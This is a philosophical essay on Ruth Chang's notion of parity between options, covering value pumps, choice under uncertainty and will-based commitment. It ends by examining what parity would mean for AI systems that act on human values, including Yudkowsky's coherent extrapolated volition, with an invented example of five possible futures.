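Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen write in *Experimental Philosophy* that experimental philosophers have often studied people's intuitions about philosophical concepts by asking laypeople for their judgments. For parity, such work can correct philosophers who assume that everyone shares their reactions. It also gives Chang some support, because people outside philosophy do accept the three premises together, and far more often when comparing law and art than when comparing two law firms. This makes it hard to dismiss the judgment as a product of reading philosophers such as Raz.

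How far this evidence supports Chang depends on what "better" means in each case. A careful drinker's honest answer may be good evidence of which drink tastes better to her. Chang accepts that people don't have the same authority over careers and policies, and large numbers of them can be wrong about those. A survey would probably also find almost everyone agreeing that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, even though that principle leads to a paradox.

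A somewhat more informative survey could specify the respect in which people are to compare the options, and offer "exactly as good", "one is better but I can't tell which" and "they can't be compared" as separate answers. If most people with a hard choice picked the second answer, Chang could no longer claim that ordinary judgment supports her against Regan. If they avoided both the second and the third, Regan and Raz would each have more to explain. But a participant who chose "they can't be compared" might mean that the options were hard to compare, or that she didn't want to compare them. We would have to find out whether the participant meant the same thing by "compared" as Chang does before using the answer against Chang.

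## How to choose between options on a par

When a legal career and a philosophical career are on a par, a person can't choose between them by taking the better one. The same is true if they are equally good or incomparable, so it might make no difference to her which of the three relations holds. Griffin thought people should treat roughly equal options as they treat equal ones, and Parfit thought they should treat imprecisely equal options as they treat incomparable ones. Chang grants that parity could be a real relation without having practical consequences of its own. But if parity plays a role in rational choice that neither equality nor incomparability can play, that is a further argument that it exists.

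Chang thinks that parity matters when we look at a series of choices. It is hard to see what difference it could make to a single choice. Chang imagines a function that takes any two options and returns the rational choice. If it returns one of them, that option is presumably better. If it returns "either", they are presumably equally good, and if it returns nothing, they are incomparable. This leaves no output for parity.

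### The value pump

Suppose you have a voucher for a skiing holiday that comes with a dollar of spending money, and a friend offers you a beach holiday in exchange. The beach holiday is on a par with the skiing holiday, with or without the dollar, so you may accept, and you do. Your friend then offers to swap the beach holiday for the same skiing holiday without the dollar. These are also on a par, so you accept again. You now have something worse than you started with, although each swap was permissible and you learned nothing new in between. In Chang's notation, you went from A+ to B to A. Philosophers call such a series a value pump. Another example is Chang's tea drinker, who swaps hot tea for coffee and then coffee for lukewarm tea.

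Value pumps can't arise with equally good options, because if A is exactly as good as B, and B is exactly as good as A+, then A is exactly as good as A+. You can repeatedly swap a £5 note for five £1 coins and back, and you will still have £5.

Chang concludes that "you may choose either" has three different senses. If two options are equally good, you may choose either, whatever else you choose. If they are incomparable, you may choose either because the choice function gives no answer and so rules out neither. If they are on a par, you may choose either only given certain assumptions about your other choices. For example, someone who gave up the skiing holiday with the dollar for the beach holiday may not then swap the beach holiday for the skiing holiday without the dollar, though she could have if she had never turned down the dollar. Chang thinks we need a fourth relation because neither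 equality nor incomparability can give this kind of permission.

### Who needs the restriction?

We can describe what goes wrong in the pump without mentioning parity. An option is unbeaten if no available alternative is better than it. If your friend had offered all three holidays at once, only the skiing holiday without the dollar would have been beaten. You end up with it in the pump because your friend offers you only two holidays at a time.

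Rabinowicz calls unbeaten options "maximal" and notes that choosing one is the standard advice when no option is at least as good as all the others. Every finite set of options has at least one unbeaten member. But the advice may be too permissive. Suppose there are only two rational ways to rank three jobs: law above legal journalism above philosophy, or philosophy above legal journalism above law. Legal journalism is unbeaten, since neither of the other jobs is above it in both rankings. Yet both rankings put another job above it, and Rabinowicz doubts that we could justify choosing such an option. He considers a stricter test, on which a choiceworthy option must have nothing above it in at least one permissible ranking. The two tests agree when there are only two options, so the stricter one doesn't prevent the money pump.

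A simple rule does stop it: never take an option worse than one you have already turned down. You can always follow this rule as long as you can keep what you have. Suppose you have X, which isn't worse than anything you have turned down, and someone offers you Y. If Y isn't better than X, you can keep X. If Y is better, you can take it, because if Y were worse than some Z you turned down earlier, X would be worse than Z too.

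The rule only uses the word "worse", so Raz can adopt it for options he considers incomparable. So can a person who has no preference between a ski holiday and a beach holiday and doesn't care how they compare in value. She avoids the pump without ranking every pair of options, so the danger of value pumps doesn't show that rational preferences must be complete. The rule has no effect on equally good options, because swapping equals never leaves you with anything worse. It therefore distinguishes parity from equality but not from incomparability.

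Chang accepts that value pumps also arise for incomparable options, but she says they have a different explanation. With incomparable options the pump comes from the choice function's failure to give an answer, while with parity it comes from the answers the function gives. This is a difference only for people who already accept that reason is silent about incomparable options, which Raz denies because he thinks reason tells us which options are eligible. Chang also criticises Gert for adding a "free-floating constraint" against being pumped, whereas defenders of parity build the constraint into the proper valuation of the options. But the last swap seems to be a mistake because you gave up something better than what you ended up with. That is a fact about the two skiing holidays, and it would be just as true if the beach holiday were incomparable with both.

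Rabinowicz suggests another explanation of the swaps. A person who makes them may be short-sighted, choosing without predicting what she will do next. If she had foreseen the second offer, she could have treated the two swaps as a single choice among three holidays and planned to end up with an unbeaten one. He adds that the same swaps could come from a change of preference or from circular preferences, so we can't infer from the swaps alone that someone has no preference between the holidays.

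Foresight only helps if you stick to the plan. Decision theorists such as Edward McClennen have defended resolute choice, in which a person follows a plan that takes account of what she did earlier. But it is hard to explain why the past should matter. For example, two people might have identical beach vouchers. One gave up a skiing holiday plus a dollar to get hers, and the other won hers in a raffle. If someone then offers to swap each voucher for the skiing holiday without the dollar, the two people have the same options and the same future. On Chang's view, the raffle winner is permitted to accept and the other person is not.

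This restriction is much less plausible over a lifetime than for two swaps in one afternoon. Suppose a woman turns down a job at a law firm to become a philosopher. Ten years later she is tired of philosophy, and the best legal job she can get is the same one with a salary $1,000 lower. The restriction forbids her to take it, because it is worse than the job she turned down. Most people would think she may take it, since the old offer expired long ago. Chang could say that her reasons have changed, and often they will have. But if the two careers were on a par all along, her reasons need not have changed for the move to make sense. The restriction is more plausible as advice for people who can see several offers coming than as a general truth about options on a par.

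### Two boxes and a dollar

Parity also makes it hard to choose when people don't know which option they will get. Doody, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, discusses a case from Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010). Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a voucher for a skiing holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday. She then adds a dollar to the larger box, whichever holiday is in it. You regard the holidays as on a par, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. The question is whether you have to take the larger box.

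Hare answers yes, using a rule he calls prospectism. Under this rule, you consider every complete ranking consistent with your preferences, work out each option's expected value on each ranking, and choose an option if it has the highest expected value on all of them. Suppose that on one ranking skiing is worth 10, the beach is worth 20, and the dollar adds 1. The larger box then has an expected value of (11 + 21)/2 = 16, and the regular box (10 + 20)/2 = 15. Swapping the values of skiing and the beach gives the same results. The larger box has the higher expected value on every ranking because both boxes offer the same chances of the same holidays and only the larger one adds a dollar.

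But you know before you open the boxes that neither is better, because that is true however the coin landed. If it landed heads, the larger box has a skiing holiday and a dollar, and the regular box has a beach holiday. If it landed tails, the holidays are swapped and the dollar is still in the larger box.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, uses a similar example to argue against rules like Hare's. You can give money either to a programme that would provide fifty extra free meals a day for homeless people or to an arts programme in a low-income school, and the two outcomes are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. Then you see a traveller with a heavy suitcase walking east, whom you could give a lift. Schoenfield thinks you may still go west. She defends the principle that if you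 are certain neither option will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either. She argues that expected value is only a tool for getting things of value, so there is no point in maximizing it when you know that this won't get you anything better. Similarly, if you know that spinach won't make you any healthier than kale, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer helping you with your health.

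The puzzle arises only with options like these. If the two holidays were equally good, the dollar would make the larger box better however the coin landed. If one of them might be better than the other, the larger box might turn out to be worse, but it would still be the better bet. The dollar can improve the larger box's prospects without making the box better in either case only when you know that neither holiday is better and that they aren't equal. Schoenfield adds that treating the holidays as a case of indeterminacy wouldn't help, because we would still have to explain how you could definitely be required to take a box that you know isn't definitely better.

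Hare also argues that every reason to take the regular box is a reason to take the larger one, and that the dollar is an extra reason to take it. Schoenfield answers that this depends on how we count reasons. If your reason for going west is to help whichever programme is there, it isn't a reason to go east. This is not very convincing, because nobody cares about a programme for being in the west. Her better reply is that when options are on a par, we already know that an extra reason for one of them may not be enough to make it the one we should choose.

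A small change to the story favours Hare. Suppose a separate coin toss fills each box, so both might contain the skiing holiday. Each box still gives you an even chance of each holiday, and the larger one still has the dollar. But now, if both contain the same holiday, the regular box is plainly worse, and in no case is it better. Schoenfield's principle no longer applies, and it is hard to see why anyone would leave the dollar. If you care only about what you will get, it is strange for the contents of the other box to make such a difference.

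Schoenfield could reply that in the original story you would be free to take the regular box if someone lifted the lids, whichever way the coin had landed. Since you know this in advance, it seems odd that you aren't free to take it now. This is a serious point, but lifting the lids would give you a new reason for choosing. You could take the beach holiday because you like the sea. Until then you don't know which box has it, so your liking for the sea favours neither box, while the dollar favours one.

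Doody thinks that Hare's rule fails in a different kind of case, where one option is never worse than another and is sometimes better. For example, suppose a die roll decides what goes in each box. On a 1 or 2, the larger box gets skiing and a dollar and the regular box gets the beach. On a 3 or 4, the larger box gets the beach and a dollar and the regular box gets skiing. On a 5 or 6, both boxes get a week in Rome, and the regular box also gets a dollar. If a dollar adds the same value to each holiday, Hare's rule requires you to take the larger box, because it has a two-in-three chance of containing the dollar. Yet the larger box is never better than the regular one, and on a 5 or 6 it is worse. Doody argues that this gives you a compelling reason to take the regular box, which undermines Hare's claim that his rule tracks what we have most reason to do.

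Martin Peterson has also objected that Hare's rule permits a series of choices that a person knows will end in a sure loss, as in the value pump. Kaivanto (2017), in *Ensemble prospectism*, proposes a refinement that avoids this objection. None of these disputes helps to show that the holidays are on a par rather than incomparable, because they depend only on the fact that adding a dollar to one holiday doesn't make it better than the other.

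### Committing and drifting

In later work, Chang (2017) gives parity a more distinctive role by arguing in *Hard Choices* that each value relation between options calls for its own kind of response.

| Relation | Fitting response |
|---|---|
| One option is better | Choose it |
| Equally good | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| On a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | "Plump" for one, without guidance from reason |

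The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described picking in 1977. Someone who takes one of two identical tins of soup picks it. She has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that one rather than the other, and her choice is rational. Chang uses "plumping" for an arbitrary selection that reason doesn't govern. Her example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Sartre held that no reasons or values exist before we choose, so on his view the young man's choice is not an exercise of rational agency. Chang thinks choices between careers or places to live clearly are exercises of rational agency, and she concludes that the options in them are comparable.

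Chang's account of commitment distinguishes two kinds of reason. Given reasons come from facts outside our will, such as that a career in philosophy would be intellectually exciting or that one in law would be secure. Will-based reasons exist because we will some fact to be a reason for us. When two careers are on a par, the given reasons have, as Chang puts it, run out. A person may then commit to the excitement of philosophy, which gives her a new reason to become a philosopher. She may now have most reason to choose philosophy, while another person with the same given reasons commits to the security of law and has most reason to choose law. Chang thinks this is how we make ourselves into the particular people we are.

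She first worked this out for personal relationships. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, points out that you might have a reason to give a kidney to your partner Harry but not to your barista. Your commitment to Harry can't just be a belief that he is wonderful, because other people could share that belief on the same evidence without being committed to him. It isn't a promise either, because a promise needs someone to receive it, and you can commit to a person who doesn't know you have. In a talk that Cheng (2025) describes in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said that your commitment to Harry can make him the best partner for you, although he was only on a par with Tom or Dick before. She added that machines can never replicate this ability.

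People who don't commit can drift. Someone who drifts into law chooses it intentionally, perhaps because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents, but she doesn't stand behind any feature of it. Chang counts drifting as rational, since it doesn't go against any given reason. In her interview with New Philosopher, she says that she drifted into law because she was the child of poor immigrants and law school was the safe choice. Being a lawyer eventually put her in a position to commit to philosophy. She thinks that people often choose the safest option for fear of making the wrong choice, and that this is a deep mistake, because a hard choice has no wrong option.

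Commitment also bears on the value pump. If you commit to the beach holiday when you give up the skiing holiday with the dollar, you may now have most reason to keep it, and so to refuse the next swap. That explains why you should stop better than a rule about your past choices does. But a drifter has no new reason to refuse. Chang also says that you can undo a commitment the next moment, so you could commit to the beach, change your mind and commit to skiing without the dollar. She would still need her earlier restriction to rule this out.

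### Can a reason be that easy to make?

It seems too easy to get a reason just by willing one. Broome (2001) argues in *Are intentions reasons?* that intentions don't create reasons, because otherwise a person could make an unjustified act mandatory by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Broome thinks that intentions only require consistency, such as intending the means if you intend the end.

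Chang has a good reply to the part of the objection about unjustified acts. As Schaab (2019) explains in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, will-based reasons on Chang's view affect what we should do only when given reasons don't settle the choice, and they can never reverse a verdict that given reasons support. So committing to a much worse job, or to a murder, can't make it right. Chang thinks this is an advantage over theories inspired by Kant on which all reasons come from the will. On those theories, it is hard to explain why we can't will ourselves reasons to do terrible things.

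This limit doesn't explain how willing could create a reason. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that such powers seem mysterious. She considers explaining them by the norms of a practice, by normative principles, or by human interests or values, and finds all of these inadequate. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun makes the less radical claim that a resolution gives us a reason in much the same way as a promise does. This is easier to accept because we already believe that promises create reasons. But Chang can't use Sun's answer, because she thinks a promise only triggers a reason we already have under a general principle about promising, whereas a commitment is itself the source of the reason.

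Schaab's main objection is that a genuine reason must be one that you can fail to act on. If you are committed to philosophy and lose interest, you can uncommit and the reason disappears, so it isn't clear when you would ever be acting against it. Chang replies that commitments have "downstream effects." Once you have committed to Harry, you may act in ways that lead him to rely on you, which gives you ordinary reasons that you can't cancel at will. That is true, but those reasons come from Harry's expectations and not from your will. Schaab proposes instead that to commit is to hold yourself accountable, which creates an obligation to yourself. This makes commitments harder to escape, but they lose some of the freedom that Chang wanted them to have.

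It is also unclear how strong a will-based reason is. The Small-Improvement Argument requires that an extra $1,000 doesn't make the legal career better than the philosophical one. If committing to the security of law can give someone most reason to choose law, then a commitment can settle a choice that an extra $1,000 can't. Chang could reply that will-based reasons aren't on the same scale as salaries and come in only after we have weighed the given reasons, so even a slight one could decide the matter. But that brings her close to Raz's view that the will chooses among eligible options.

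Raz says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, your wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang objects that if your wanting the pear is relevant, it should already have counted when you compared the fruits, and you can't count it again. If it wasn't relevant, making it relevant changes the question. But Chang's own view seems to allow the same double counting, since someone who commits to the excitement of philosophy already had that excitement as one of the given reasons. She replies that one fact can give two reasons if one has its source in the facts and the other in the will. This makes her view consistent, but it will only persuade people who already accept that the will can be a source of reasons. Raz could use the same distinction to say that people commit to one of two incomparable careers.

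It isn't obvious that people in hard choices have to do anything more than pick. Chang says that tossing a coin between a legal career and a philosophical one would be irrational, because the careers aren't equally good. Yet she allows people to drift into law because it is the path of least resistance. If that is rational, it is hard to see why a woman who has thought carefully about both careers and still can't decide would be irrational to toss a coin. Chang is right that the toss wouldn't show that law is the better career, but neither would drifting. The woman could treat the toss as another way of drifting. In that case picking is permissible, and Chang has described something more that people can do when they care about the life they are choosing.

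## What parity would mean for AI that acts on human values

Chang thinks that when a legal career and a philosophical one are on a par, only the person choosing can commit to one of them. That is a problem for machines that choose on people's behalf. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that such machines should recognize hard choices and put the human "in the loop". Developers already include humans in some automated decisions, for example by letting someone abort an attack by an autonomous weapon. Under Chang's proposal, a machine would stop at a hard choice even if it had made no mistake and lacked no information.

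Ruth Chang argues in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021) that current AI systems can't account for parity because they treat values like lengths or weights. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the reward function developers use to train a system, which turns each result into a single number, as a utility function does. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang calls for AI systems to be fundamentally rewired.

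Training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with a single numerical score may make parity hard to teach, but it doesn't rule it out. A teacher can mark essays about Mozart and Michelangelo out of 100 and give the highest mark to one that concludes that neither was more creative, because the marks rank the essays, not the artists. Developers can likewise reward a model for answering that neither of two careers is better and asking what the user cares about.

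The objection is stronger against systems that score the options themselves. Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes two ways such a system can pursue several goals. It can give each goal a weight and add up the results, so one option wins unless there is an exact tie. Or it can discard an option only when another does at least as well on every goal and better on one, which leaves too many options. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both remain, because the cake does better on enjoyment. Wang suggests using several slightly different weightings at once. If they all favour the same option, the system chooses it, and if they conflict, it treats the choice as hard. This is a conceptual proposal that Wang hasn't tested.

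Wang also doubts that a human can always step in, since a self-driving car that passed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat its purpose. Wang thinks some hard choices don't need a human anyway, and that it is fine to toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Chang, however, holds that how the options compare in a hard choice never makes a coin toss permissible.

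Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, point out that parity isn't transitive, and think a system would therefore have to learn it as a fact about each pair of options. A thousand job candidates form 499,500 pairs. Wang's weightings might remove the need to learn each pair separately, because a system could store a few scores for each candidate and calculate which pairs are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren's other worry is harder to answer. If designers tell a robot to always choose P over R when the two are on a par, it may later have to choose between P and a slightly better R, which may be a new hard choice.

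Nobody seems to have shown that any of these designs works. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project, led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, to build simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee, and the committee's answer would also affect how the system handled later ones. The team was also prototyping an app to help people with personal choices. The team doesn't appear to have published any results. A test would have to allow for people differing over which choices are hard, as they did in Messerli and Reuter's surveys.

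### An AI that acts on what people would want

Stopping to ask is a natural design for a machine that helps one person choose a career. What parity would mean is less clear for a value extrapolator, an imagined AI that acts on what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected more. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should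 act on those wishes where they agree. He means this as a starting point, and the AI would also work out whether people would want to replace the procedure itself.

Yudkowsky expects people's extrapolated wishes to be unclear in places. They may be unpredictable, which he calls spread, or contradictory, which he calls muddle. Someone is muddled if, for example, he wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one. When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He accepts that there may be nothing that humanity wants in this sense.

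The usual objection to coherent extrapolated volition is that people's extrapolated wishes would diverge. In *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter argues that coherence gets harder the more we extrapolate, and that it would be better to find what people agree on first and extrapolate from there. Yudkowsky responds to this kind of worry by arguing that many disagreements depend on factual mistakes or on impulses people would rather not have.

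Parity would be a problem even if that reply fully succeeded. Suppose that, after all the learning and reflection, everyone agreed that a future with more liberty and a future with closer communities were on a par. There would be no spread or muddle, but this agreement still wouldn't determine which future the extrapolator should bring about. Wang makes a similar point about AI in general, that ethics experts could agree with certainty about which values matter and still agree that no exact set of weights is correct.

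Chang and Goodman make their own version of this objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI should start out uncertain about human values and learn them by observing what people choose. Goodman argues that if Alice chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet, we can't conclude that she thinks the pie is at least as good, because she may think they are on a par. Chang adds that people create some of their values by choosing, so earlier behaviour can't reveal those values. Both points seem to apply to Yudkowsky's proposal too.

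If Alice is rational and knows how both desserts taste, her choice still shows that she doesn't think the sorbet is better. Many such choices could show which options people regard as worse than others, even if they can't show which of the remaining options is best. But Wang is right that a single choice of Lisbon over Barcelona could mean that the traveller preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she came to prefer it.

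### Five futures

Neither Yudkowsky nor Chang works through a case where an extrapolator has to compare futures that are on a par. The example below is invented, and the arguments that use it aren't theirs.

Suppose five possible futures differ only in how much liberty and community people have in them, and that each gets a score out of ten for both. L has a lot of liberty and little community, and L+ is the same with slightly more liberty. C has a lot of community and little liberty, M is a mixture, and D is poor in both. If liberty has weight w, community has weight 1 − w, and a future's total is

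w × liberty + (1 − w) × community.

Suppose also that people who had learned and reflected as much as Yudkowsky wants would regard every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as admissible and none as the correct one.

| Future | Liberty | Community | Total if w = 0.4 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| L+ | 8.2 | 4 | 5.68 | 6.1 | 6.52 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
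| M | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

L+ scores higher than L on every weighting, and D scores lower than every other option, so the extrapolator can drop L and D. None of the remaining three beats another on every weighting. L+ beats C when w is above about 0.49 and loses to C when w is below that. M beats C when w is above 0.5 and beats L+ when w is below about 0.48. The example also follows the pattern of the Small-Improvement Argument, since L+ is better than L but neither is better or worse than C.

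The weights also rule out some futures that are not inferior in every respect. A future with 9 for liberty and 1 for community would have more liberty than any of the five, so Wang's method, which discards only dominated options, would keep it. But its total would be between 4.2 and 5.8, and L+ scores higher on every admissible weighting.

In this example, two futures are on a par when admissible weightings rank them in opposite orders. This criterion is a version of Rabinowicz's model of permissible preference orderings, which Chang doesn't accept as an account of what parity is. She would also object that nobody can measure liberty and community in common units. She could still use the numbers to illustrate a case in which two futures drop out and three remain.

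If the lowest admissible weight were 0.5 instead of 0.4, L+ would have the highest total on every weighting, and there would be no hard choice. So whoever sets the limits could decide which future people get without appearing to choose one. An extrapolator is supposed to avoid this by asking what weights people would accept if they knew more. More knowledge might narrow the range until one future has the highest total on every remaining weighting. Defenders of parity expect that this won't always happen, but the example can't show whether they are right.

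### What the five readings would leave open

Suppose the extrapolator has got this far and finds no winner. What it should do next depends partly on why there is no winner.

| Reading of the hard case | How the futures compare | What the extrapolator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One weight is correct, but nobody knows which | Find out, or take the best bet |
| Equality | L, C and M are exactly equal, so L+ is better than all of them | Choose L+ |
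| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that L+ is better than C | Make "better" more precise, or leave it open |
| Incomparability | L+, C and M stand in no positive value relation | Treat all three as eligible |
| Parity | L+, C and M are comparable, but none is better and they aren't equal | On Chang's view, let people commit |

Regan would say that there is a correct weight. If it were 0.45, C would be the best future, and an extrapolator that knew enough would find this out. If it couldn't find the weight and treated every value from 0.4 to 0.6 as equally likely, the expected total would be 6.1 for L+ and 6.0 for C and M, so L+ would be the best bet. That small advantage would decide humanity's future, though it wouldn't settle the choice if the futures were on a par. If parity is real, an AI that treated every hard case as a case of uncertainty would be confident about choices like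 this one when it shouldn't be.

The difference also shows that Chang goes too far in *Human in the Loop!* when she says that tossing a coin is always permissible under uncertainty. She compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes. But a doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs will cure a patient shouldn't toss a coin if one of them is more likely to work.

If "better" is merely vague, there is no hidden weight to find. Chang thinks we could then permissibly make the word precise in an arbitrary way. But choosing a weight of 0.45 rather than 0.55 would make C the best future instead of L+, and people could still reasonably argue about whether liberty deserved more weight. Someone who agrees with Broome about hard cases doesn't have to let an AI settle that argument with an arbitrary choice.

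Chang also says that incomparable options are outside the scope of rational choice, so a machine may choose between them at random. Raz needn't agree. In his view, reason rules out L and D, and the will chooses among the eligible futures that remain. He could naturally add that the wills of the people who have to live in the future should decide, rather than the AI choosing at random.

Vagueness, incomparability and parity therefore leave the extrapolator in much the same position. It can discard L and D, but it shouldn't claim to have found that L+, C or M is best. The main difference is that Chang thinks people can then commit to one of the futures, though Raz could say the same about incomparable options.

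The case for asking people to choose doesn't depend on parity. In the Cherwell interview, Chang compares an AI that chooses for us with well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor. The choice may not be a bad one, but the child becomes the version of herself that her parents want. That would also be true if medicine and the career she would have chosen were equally good. Similarly, a hospital's computer shouldn't choose a baby's name even if two names would be equally good.

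Asking people to choose among L+, C and M is safe in one respect, because the three futures are on a par and so none is worse than another. When one option is better, people may choose the worse one, and an AI that cares about the result has a reason not to let them.

### Tossing a coin or finding a compromise

An extrapolator might try to avoid asking by tossing a coin between L+ and C, which would give each an equal chance. The toss wouldn't show which future is better, but the extrapolator only needs to bring about one of them. If a person may drift into a career, it isn't obvious why an AI may not let humanity drift into L+. Chang's best answer is probably that a person who drifts gives up only her own opportunity to commit, while the AI would give up everyone's.

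M is never the best future on any admissible weighting, although it looks like a sensible compromise and no other future beats it on every weighting. Its total is always 6, while either L+ or C has a total above 6.04 whatever the weight. Legal journalism is in the same position in Rabinowicz's example of the three jobs.

A fair toss between L+ and C has an expected total of between 6.04 and 6.06, depending on the weight, which is higher than M's total on every admissible weighting. Hare's rule for the two holiday boxes would therefore require the extrapolator to toss the coin and would forbid the compromise, M. But the extrapolator knows that the result will be on a par with M whichever way the coin lands, so by Schoenfield's principle it is free to choose M. Whether an AI may take the moderate option thus depends on the unresolved dispute between Hare's rule and Schoenfield's principle.

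This argument assumes that we can add up weighted scores. If a little more liberty matters much more to people who have hardly any, and likewise for community, M could be better than both extremes. In that case it is reasonable to prefer compromise, but the choice isn't hard.

Another compromise would let some people live in L+ and others in C. If people could move freely between them, each person would face a smaller choice about her own life. Yudkowsky thinks giving everyone their own wish might be a good final arrangement, but he rejects it as a starting point because a collective procedure can later choose to divide people up, while separate individual procedures have no way to redesign the whole. A divided world might also have less community than C, so it would be a sixth future that still has to be compared with the others.

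### Waiting and handing the choice back

Yudkowsky's answer to unsettled questions is to leave options open and wait for people to decide, which fits Chang's view well. Yudkowsky doubts that a grand unifying theory of what we should care about exists, and thinks we may have to find the answer "by making the decision". He also doesn't want people to rely on the AI for answers, because they might lose the ability to work things out for themselves.

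But waiting can make every option worse. Suppose a year's delay takes half a point off both scores of every future. If people choose L+ after a year, they will get 7.7 for liberty and 3.5 for community, which is worse than choosing L+ at the start. The same is true of C and M. This is like the value pump, except that the chooser can't avoid it by keeping what she has, because she has nothing yet. Delay is worthwhile only if people gain enough from making the choice themselves. Chang can say that they do, because it lets them commit. But if nobody commits, the case for waiting will be just as good next year. At some point the extrapolator would need a deadline and a plan for what to do when it passes.

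Handing the choice back also raises the question of who should make it. Chang describes commitment as personal, but a whole future affects everyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare it to a meeting, which can make a binding decision that no outsider can make for it in advance. Organizations already face small versions of this problem. Goodman's example is a hiring algorithm, for which there are many mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which can't generally hold at once. He concludes that they are on a par and that people have to commit to one. But one definition could still be better than another it conflicts with, just as one candidate can be better than another when there is only one vacancy. If Goodman is right about some of the definitions, though, a company or a legislature would have to commit as a group.

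Commitment could make things worse when the choice is between whole futures. Everyone may agree at first that L+ and C are on a par. If half of the people then commit to liberty and the other half to community, the two halves have most reason to want different futures. Their agreement has become a conflict, and the extrapolator has less coherence to act on than before it asked. People could then vote, but that would only show which side is larger.

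Many of the people who will live in the chosen future don't exist yet, so they can't commit to it now. Yudkowsky raises a similar problem when he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, since people in 1800 would have found much of life in 2000 horrifying. This gives the extrapolator a reason to prefer options that later generations can reverse.

### Predicting what people would commit to

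If an extrapolator could predict the answer, it might not need to ask. It predicts that Fred would want box B and gives it to him before he finds out where the diamond is. If it could also predict that people would commit to C, it could bring about C.

Cheng reports Chang's reply that machines can predict how we would commit in a hard choice, but that their values and ours will become misaligned if we don't actually commit. Fred's case is different because he has a reason to choose box B before anyone makes a prediction, since the diamond is in it. The prediction only helps the extrapolator find out what Fred already has reason to want. If L+ and C are on a par, nothing about them settles the choice as the diamond does for Fred. On Chang's view, people would get most reason to choose C by committing to it, and they haven't committed.

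Promises work in a similar way. Knowing that your neighbour would promise to lend you her car if you asked doesn't entitle you to take it. She might not mind, and people who find themselves in C might be as happy as if they had chosen it. They might even commit to C later. Chang can accept this and still say that until they do, they are living in a future that the AI chose.

The prediction may also be less definite than it sounds. Suppose the extrapolator modelled a thousand ways in which humanity's reflection could go, and people committed to C in 600 of them and to L+ in 400. The 60 percent majority would be evidence of what people tend to do, but not that C was better, because in every case the two futures were on a par before anyone committed. Choosing C for this reason would be picking. Yudkowsky's idea of spread covers this case, and he would advise keeping both futures available.

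More detailed predictions would bring a different problem. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might simulate people so precisely that the simulations would themselves be people. Such a simulation might really commit to C, but its commitment would not bind the original person any more than her twin's would.

### What is a whole future good as?

So far the example has treated liberty and community as if it were clear how they contribute to a single value. But if Chang is right to doubt that one supervalue includes all the others, it isn't obvious what that single value could be.

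A utilitarian would compare the futures by total well-being, so L+ and C would be on a par only if their totals were. Yudkowsky's standard is what people would want on reflection. That standard concerns how people would respond to the futures, which Chang thinks is a separate question from how the futures compare. If people would want C because it is better, we still need to know in what respect it is better.

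We could stipulate "goodness as a future" and list liberty and community under it, but as with careers, a bare list would not settle how L+ compares with C. Chang thinks that circumstances help to determine how much things count, as in her example of the research university and the teaching college. She doesn't discuss whole futures, but her view is hard to apply to them. A college has a purpose and a setting before it hires anyone, but a whole future includes nearly every purpose and setting that people will ever have, so little is left outside it to fix the weights, or even the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

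The present circumstances of the people choosing might help determine the weights. People who had just escaped a tyranny could have good reason to give liberty more weight than people who had just come through a civil war would. But then the weights would depend on when the extrapolation took place, and people a century later would have no special reason to accept them.

Some comparisons would still be possible without such a covering value. L+ has more liberty than L, L has more than D, and all three have the same amount of community. Chang accepts that ranking options like these needs no further value, so the extrapolator could still drop L and D. It would have more trouble dropping the future that scores 9 for liberty and 1 for community, because that requires some idea of how the two values weigh against each other.

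The extrapolator could also ask a narrower question. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI not to decide their future, but only to give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them. Goodness as first aid is a much more definite covering value than goodness as a future. An intervention that prevents a catastrophe and keeps L+, C and M all available is plausibly better first aid than one that prevents the same catastrophe and leaves only C. The extrapolator could act on that without comparing the three futures. It might still face hard choices about the first aid itself, such as how much liberty to restrict to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.
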